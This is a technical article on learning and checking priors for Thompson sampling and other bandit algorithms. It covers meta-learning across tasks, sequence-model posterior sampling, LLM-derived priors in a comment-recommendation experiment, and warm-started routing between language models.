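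With longer lists of models, beliefs can also concentrate on a few models and keep shifting among them. Under mild symmetry assumptions, the conditions for every model to keep some weight become harder to meet as the list grows.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), an earlier working paper, has a more general but weaker guarantee. It shows that Thompson sampling drops a model exponentially fast if another model fits better whichever actions the learner takes. The learner may still keep several models that lead to poor actions, so the theorem only bounds the average loss per round by a constant. In simulations where the learner assumed a smooth quadratic reward curve but the true curve had a kink or a dip, the loss per round did not fall to zero.

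## How are priors learned, and what have they gained in tests?

A streaming service that recommends films to thousands of new users faces a separate bandit problem for each one. Their tastes differ but come from one population, so what the service learns about one user helps a little with the next. Each problem, called a task, is one instance played for T rounds. Its means come from a prior that all the tasks share and the learner does not know.

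### Meta-Thompson sampling

The best-known method for learning such a prior is MetaTS, which Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible priors, and in each task it repeats three steps:

1. Draw one prior from this distribution.
2. Run Thompson sampling from that prior for T rounds.
3. Use the task's rewards to update the distribution over priors.

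In one of their examples, the learner faces two Bernoulli arms and knows that one of two priors is right. Under the first prior, arm 1's success probability follows Beta(6, 2) and arm 2's follows Beta(2, 6). The second prior swaps the arms. Under either prior, the favoured arm is better in 98.5% of tasks, so finding the better arm in a single task gives odds of about 68 to 1 for the prior that favours it. Later tasks then need little exploration.

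With Gaussian arms, the learner has to estimate each arm's prior mean. Suppose an arm's mean varies between tasks with standard deviation s, and the learner plays the arm N times in one task. That task raises the precision of the estimated prior mean by

1 / (s² + σ²/N)

Extra pulls within a task shrink only the second term, because even a perfectly measured task is one draw from the population. With s = 0.1 and σ = 1, one pull in each of 50 tasks gives about as much information about the prior mean as 100 pulls in one task.

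Kveton and colleagues simulated 20 tasks of 200 rounds each and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared MetaTS with Thompson sampling given the true prior and with Thompson sampling that started every task from the same vague prior. In each of three problems, with two coins, two Gaussian arms and ten linked arms, MetaTS's regret per task approached that of Thompson sampling with the true prior after a few tasks. The benefit shrank when tasks differed about as much as the candidate priors did, because even the right prior then gives little information about the next task.

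### Which costs are shared between tasks

For M tasks with K Gaussian arms, Kveton and colleagues' bound on total regret has the following form, apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms:

M · √K · (√(T + n0 · K) − √(n0 · K)) + K · T² · √M

The first term bounds the regret of Thompson sampling with the true prior, whose strength is n0. The second bounds the extra regret from having to learn the prior. After j tasks, the error in the estimated prior mean is of order 1/√j, and adding these errors over M tasks gives a total of order √M. The factor T² arises for the same reason as in Simchowitz and colleagues' bound for a slightly wrong prior.

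Dividing by M gives the regret per task. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the regret per task from learning the prior but doesn't change the first term. Evidence about the prior accumulates because all the tasks share it, but the arms' means are new in each task, so even a learner that knows the prior exactly must find out which of two similar arms is better. For two coins with uniform priors, the leading term of the Bayes regret is 14 at T = 10,000, and the learner incurs it in every such task, however well it knows the prior. The exception is a population with no spread, where every task is the same instance and the tasks together form one long bandit problem.

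The bound describes how regret scales, but its learning term is far too large to predict when learning the prior becomes worthwhile. In the simulated Gaussian problem, knowing the prior roughly halves the bound's first term compared with using the vague prior. If we ignore all constants, the learning term still exceeds that saving until about 96 million tasks, whereas MetaTS needed only a few. This is partly because the proof uses only one pull of each arm per task.

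### When the width of the prior is also unknown

MetaTS in its Gaussian form assumes that the learner knows s. *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update* (Peleg, Pearl and Meir, 2022) drops this assumption for linear bandits, where every arm's mean depends on a common vector of coefficients. Its learner starts each task with a few random choices, then switches to Thompson sampling or a similar method. If the estimated prior is close enough to the true one, regret is at most (1 + k) times the regret with the true prior, plus a smaller term, and k shrinks as the estimation error shrinks. Over M tasks, the extra regret from learning the prior is of order √(MT), ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of T²√M. At T = 200, this replaces a factor of 40,000 with one of about 14. The theorem holds only if the available arms vary at random between rounds or fill a whole ball, so it doesn't cover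 a fixed list of separate arms.

Peleg and colleagues also require the estimated prior to be at least as wide as the true one, which takes some care. Suppose s = 0.1, σ = 1 and the learner has 25 rewards from an arm in each of 20 past tasks. The arm's observed average then has variance 0.05 across tasks, of which 0.01 is s² and 0.04 is noise. The natural estimate of s² is the observed variance minus 0.04. This estimate is negative in about 29% of samples, which would mean an infinitely strong prior, whereas the true prior strength n0 is 100.

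A common remedy is prior widening, which adds a margin to the estimated variance. Bastani and colleagues proposed it for pricing experiments. In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025) extended it to problems where each choice also affects later situations. They estimate the prior's covariance only from an exploratory phase at the start of each task, because they need unbiased estimates and a learner that drops an arm after bad luck leaves that arm's average reward too low.

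Learning the prior's width, or covariance, takes many more tasks in their theory. With a known covariance, their bound improves on learning without a prior after about H² tasks, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With an unknown covariance, this takes about N²H² tasks, where N is the number of episodes per task. For N = 100, that is 10,000 times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) uses empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. Users arrive at several related bandits in random order, and some bandits may get very few users. The method expresses each bandit's coefficients in terms of a shared average, then estimates that average from the pooled data and substitutes it back. It also estimates how the coefficients vary together between bandits, setting weak correlations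 to zero.

Their regret bounds, published in October 2025, hold for fixed coefficients, whereas most earlier results on related bandits, including those for MetaTS, averaged over the prior. In simulations, their method had less regret than one designed for bandits that differ in only a few coefficients, even when the simulated bandits fitted that description.

### Sequence models as posterior samplers

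A news site has the text of every article as well as records of past clicks. It is hard to write down a prior for an article's click rate given its headline, but training a model to predict the next click from the headline and the clicks so far is routine. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, turned such a model into a Thompson sampler. For each article, the learner

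1. gives the model the headline and the real outcomes so far;
2. has it generate the next outcome, adds that outcome to the sequence, and repeats until the sequence covers the whole horizon;
3. averages the real and generated outcomes.

It then shows the article with the highest average. If the model's predictions are right, this average is an exact draw from the posterior distribution of the article's average reward over the horizon.

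A coin example shows why this works. With a uniform prior on the success rate, after s successes and f failures, the next flip succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). If the learner simulates flips with this formula, updating the counts after each one, the long-run success rate is a draw from Beta(s + 1, f + 1), the distribution that Thompson sampling samples from directly.

Generating only one outcome per arm is not enough. Suppose the model has learned that two coins have success probabilities of exactly 0.5 and 0.4. A learner that generates one flip of each, plays the winner and breaks ties at random has a 45% chance of playing the worse coin in every round, which adds 450 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. A single generated outcome reflects both the noise in the reward and the uncertainty about the arm's mean, but only the uncertainty is a reason to explore.

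Cai and colleagues proved a bound on Bayes regret that depends on the model's prediction loss on past data. Over a whole sequence, the model's logarithmic loss exceeds the best possible loss by the KL divergence between the true distribution of sequences and the model's. If this excess is small, the generated sequences resemble real ones, and the learner chooses much as it would with the true prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) proves a similar bound for contextual bandits. This bound holds for any type of sequence model, including models whose predictions depend on the order of past outcomes.

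A developer can therefore compare candidate models on past data before using any of them to choose arms. The guarantee still holds only on average over instances like those in the data. A model's error may persist as real outcomes accumulate, whereas a wrong Gaussian prior mean has less and less effect on any arm the learner keeps playing.

### Language-model scores as Beta priors

A language model can supply a prior when there are no past tasks. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NAVER Webtoon, a digital-comics platform that shows readers' comments to draw people to new comics. Each comment is an arm and a click is a reward.

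GPT-4.1 first gave every comment a base score between 0 and 1 for general appeal. One version of the prior, the gender prior, adjusted the score for how men or women were likely to respond. The other, the content prior, raised the score of comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the title. With μ for the adjusted score, the starting distribution was Beta(α, β), where

α = 1 + 40μ and β = 1 + 40(1 − μ)

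with 40μ and 40(1 − μ) rounded to whole numbers. The scores thus counted for 40 displays. The median comment received 12 displays in a week and about a quarter received 40 or more, so the prior outweighed the data for most comments. Lee and colleagues chose this strength to make the prior's effect visible, and did not optimise it. The system also discarded clicks older than seven days. For a comment with little traffic, the prior therefore never faded.

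In a four-week test in March and April 2026, about 595,000 users saw comments chosen using the gender prior, the content prior or a uniform prior. The uniform prior gave a click rate of 1.82%. The gender prior raised it by 1.5% in relative terms, within the margin of error, and the content prior lowered it by 5.7%. Readers who clicked were slightly more likely to go on to read the title with the gender or content prior than with the uniform one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

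The gains were larger for comments with a short record. Among comments with 10 to 49 earlier displays, the gender prior raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content prior raised it by 7.8%. Among those with 200 or more, the gender prior raised it by 3.1% and the content prior lowered it by 4.2%. Neither prior had a significant effect during a comment's first ten displays, when one would expect a prior to matter most. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result, because the priors themselves influenced which comments reached each number of displays.

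The scores were also too high, because the prompt placed typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, about ten times the real click rate. At the average click rate, a comment scored 0.4 needs about 120 displays before its posterior mean falls to that of an untested comment scored 0.1, and few comments get that many in a week. This may help explain why both language-model versions concentrated their displays on fewer comments than the uniform prior did.

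Other researchers have language models supply data instead of scores. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains the starting policy on simulated user interactions. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) found no benefit from adding a language model's judgements as fictitious observations. On 200 real news articles with five shown per round, this warm start had 1% more regret over 10,000 rounds than starting without it.

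Using the language model only to group similar articles, and making the random draws within a group move together, reduced regret by 41%. A control experiment gives reason for caution about such gains. On simulated arms without real groups, random groups reduced regret by 14%, as much as accurate ones. Without any groups, shrinking the spread of every posterior draw to 0.6 of its normal value reduced regret by 27% over 2,500 rounds and by 1% over 25,000. Much of the groups' apparent value on these problems came from exploring less.

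The wording of a problem can also change a language model's choices. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports an experiment with noise-free rewards in which a language model chose the arms itself. Changing only the arms' labels moved its choices from nearly optimal to nearly the worst possible.

### Warm starts for model routing

In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) studied a router that sends each request to one of three language models, using a linear UCB policy with 26 features of the request. The warm start came from 8,374 earlier prompts that all three models had answered, and was given the weight of 1,164 observations. The test replayed 1,824 further prompts with stored quality scores, with 20 runs at each of four spending limits.

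| Spending limit | Regret without a prior | Regret with the prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 55.0 | 37% |
| Loose | 114.0 | 83.6 | 27% |
| Moderate | 147.5 | 133.9 | 9%, not significant |
| Tight | 213.3 | 161.2 | 24% |

The warm start also made results more consistent. Under the tight limit, the standard deviation between runs fell from 41.8 to 4.6.

The percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the router without a prior used an exploration bonus five times as large, the setting that worked best for it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the prior and the lower exploration. With no spending limit, the two routers' regret differed by 10 after 200 requests and by 32 at the end, whereas a prior that only replaced early exploration would have gained most of its advantage at the start. Second, regret is measured against the best model for each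 individual prompt, which no router could always identify. Sending every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, would have given a regret of about 57, close to the warm-started router's 55.

Taberner-Miller then varied the prior's quality and strength in tests with no spending limit. An inverted prior swapped the scores of the best and worst models. The median regret without a prior was 78.2.

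| Prior strength | Accurate prior | Inverted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| 100 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 | 55.5 | 106.9 |

A weak prior achieved over half of the available gain, and inverting it did no measurable harm. A representative sample of 1,680 prompts worked as well as the full set. Priors built from a single subject, such as school mathematics, still reduced regret.

The inverted prior was a fairly mild test. It left the estimate for the middle model, Mistral Large, unchanged, and that model scored 0.923 on average against Gemini's 0.932. The router only had to learn that the favoured model was worse than predicted, which it could do by using that model. It also gradually forgot old information, including the prior. Neither safeguard exists when a fixed prior underrates every good arm, as in the example of the exponential waits.

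### Simulations with many arms

With 2,000 arms and 50,000 rounds, a learner has an average of 25 rounds per arm, so any hint about which arms are good is valuable. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) simulated coins with success probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Their "informative" prior set each arm's prior mean equal to its true mean, and their noisy prior added an error with standard deviation 0.3. Both priors had a strength of 4.

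Only some of the policies received the prior, and they used it in different ways. The softmax policies choose arms at random, favouring those with high scores more strongly over time. The table gives the regret of the softmax policies and of Thompson sampling at T = 50,000.

| Policy | Use of the prior | 20 arms, noisy | 2,000 arms, noisy | 2,000 arms, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Starts from it | 123 | 1,166 | 908 |
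| Softmax on posterior means | Starts from it | 588 | 174 | 77 |
| Softmax with a prior anchor | Adds the prior mean to every score | 1,448 | 1,242 | 1,031 |
| Softmax on average rewards | None | 721 | About 2,000 | About 2,000 |

The very low regret of 77 depends on a prior that nobody could have in practice. The prior ranked the arms almost perfectly before the first round, so a learner could have found one of the best arms without any data. Thompson sampling didn't benefit fully from this ranking. A prior strength of 4 implies an uncertainty of up to 0.22 in each mean, so the learner kept exploring to correct errors that the prior didn't have. UCB1 received no prior, so its much higher regret doesn't show how an optimistic policy would use one.

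The results for the noisy prior are more realistic. With 2,000 arms, it lowered Thompson sampling's regret from 2,148 under a flat prior to 1,166. With 20 arms, Thompson sampling's regret was 102 under the flat prior and 123 under the noisy one, a difference well within the margin of error. Softmax on posterior means did much worse than Thompson sampling with 20 arms, but no worse than softmax without a prior.

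The noisy prior clearly hurt only the anchored policy, whose regret doubled when there were 20 arms. That policy ranks arms by the sum of the prior mean and the average reward, so the prior has the same weight after 10,000 pulls as after one. If the prior overrates an arm by more than that arm's gap, the policy can keep pulling that arm forever.

### Choosing and checking the prior strength

One way to choose n0 is to decide how soon new data should outweigh the prior. Taberner-Miller set this point at 500 requests. Without forgetting, n0 would be 500, but the router's rate of forgetting raised it to 1,164. Designers can then check the choice against past tasks and limit n0 according to the harm a wrong prior would do.

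To choose n0, the developer estimates the prior from some past tasks, simulates the policy on other, held-out tasks at several values of n0, and keeps the value with the lowest average regret. This requires either rewards for arms that the original policy didn't play or a good simulator. By standard statistical theory, the averages become accurate as the number of held-out tasks grows, but rare failures are easy to miss. If a prior fails badly in one task in a hundred, a sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. For sequence models, theory also supports measuring the prediction loss on held-out data, because that loss appears in the regret bound.

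A prior has good coverage if its 90% intervals contain about 90% of the arm means in new tasks. The developer sees averages of N rewards rather than true means, so the intervals should be computed with variance s² + σ²/N. If too many averages fall outside, n0 is too high or the prior means are wrong. With 100 independent arms, a calibrated prior's intervals will usually contain 84 to 96 of the averages.

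A prior can have good overall coverage and still underrate the best arm, which is the error that adds the most regret. The arms that turned out best are therefore worth checking separately. Even if the prior is calibrated, they will lie above their prior means on average, so the fair comparison is with the best arms in instances simulated from the prior. The Bayes regret theorems assume calibration, but no theorem here shows that passing a coverage test guarantees a bound on regret.

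Lee and colleagues checked the ranking more simply, by grouping comments by prior score and comparing the groups' click rates. The clicks came from users who had the uniform prior, so the scores had not influenced what they saw. Click rates rose with the gender-specific scores but showed no clear pattern with the content scores, which is consistent with the content prior's poor result.

**A cap on strength.** The waiting times for a wrong prior suggest a limit. Let d be the amount by which the prior might place the best arm below the runner-up's true mean. An optimistic learner that knows the runner-up's mean first tries the best arm by round W if

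n0 ≤ 2σ² · log W / d²

For d = 0.5, σ = 1 and W = 100, the cap is 37. For Thompson sampling, an average first wait of 100 rounds corresponds to a cap of about 22. One possible value for d is the largest such error the prior has made on past tasks. This formula is a rough calculation that no regret theorem supports. Regret theorems do support Peleg and colleagues' requirement that the prior be sufficiently wide and MIN-UCB's limit on the bias of stored data.

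Kakaria and colleagues tested an automatic cap that reduces the language model's influence when the arms it favours stop matching the best performers. When the groups were deliberately misleading, the cap cut the extra regret from 16.5% to 1.8%. They proved that if the mismatch continues, the policy soon behaves like one without the groups, but they did not prove a regret bound.

**A flat-prior comparison.** The most direct test of a learned prior randomly assigns some tasks to the same policy with a flat prior. Only the prior should differ between the groups, since the effect of exploring less could be mistaken for a benefit of the prior. Randomisation makes the comparison unbiased, but small savings are hard to detect in total rewards. In the running example at T = 10,000, noise gives each task's total reward a standard deviation of 100, so detecting a saving of 5 with 80% probability would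 take more than 6,000 tasks in each group.

Counting wrong pulls is far more efficient. After the tasks have ended, the developer can estimate each wrong arm's gap and multiply it by the number of times that arm was pulled, which removes most of the reward noise. Typical regret in that example has a standard deviation of 17, so about 180 tasks per group would be enough if the gaps were known accurately.

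A learner with only one long task cannot compare groups of tasks, but it can run both versions side by side and gradually favour the one that earns more reward. Kakaria and colleagues name this method, called corralling, as the principled alternative to their own safeguard. Its regret guarantees typically include a term of order √T, which at T = 10,000 is on the scale of 100. That is far more than the regret of 5 that a correct prior worth ten observations would save.
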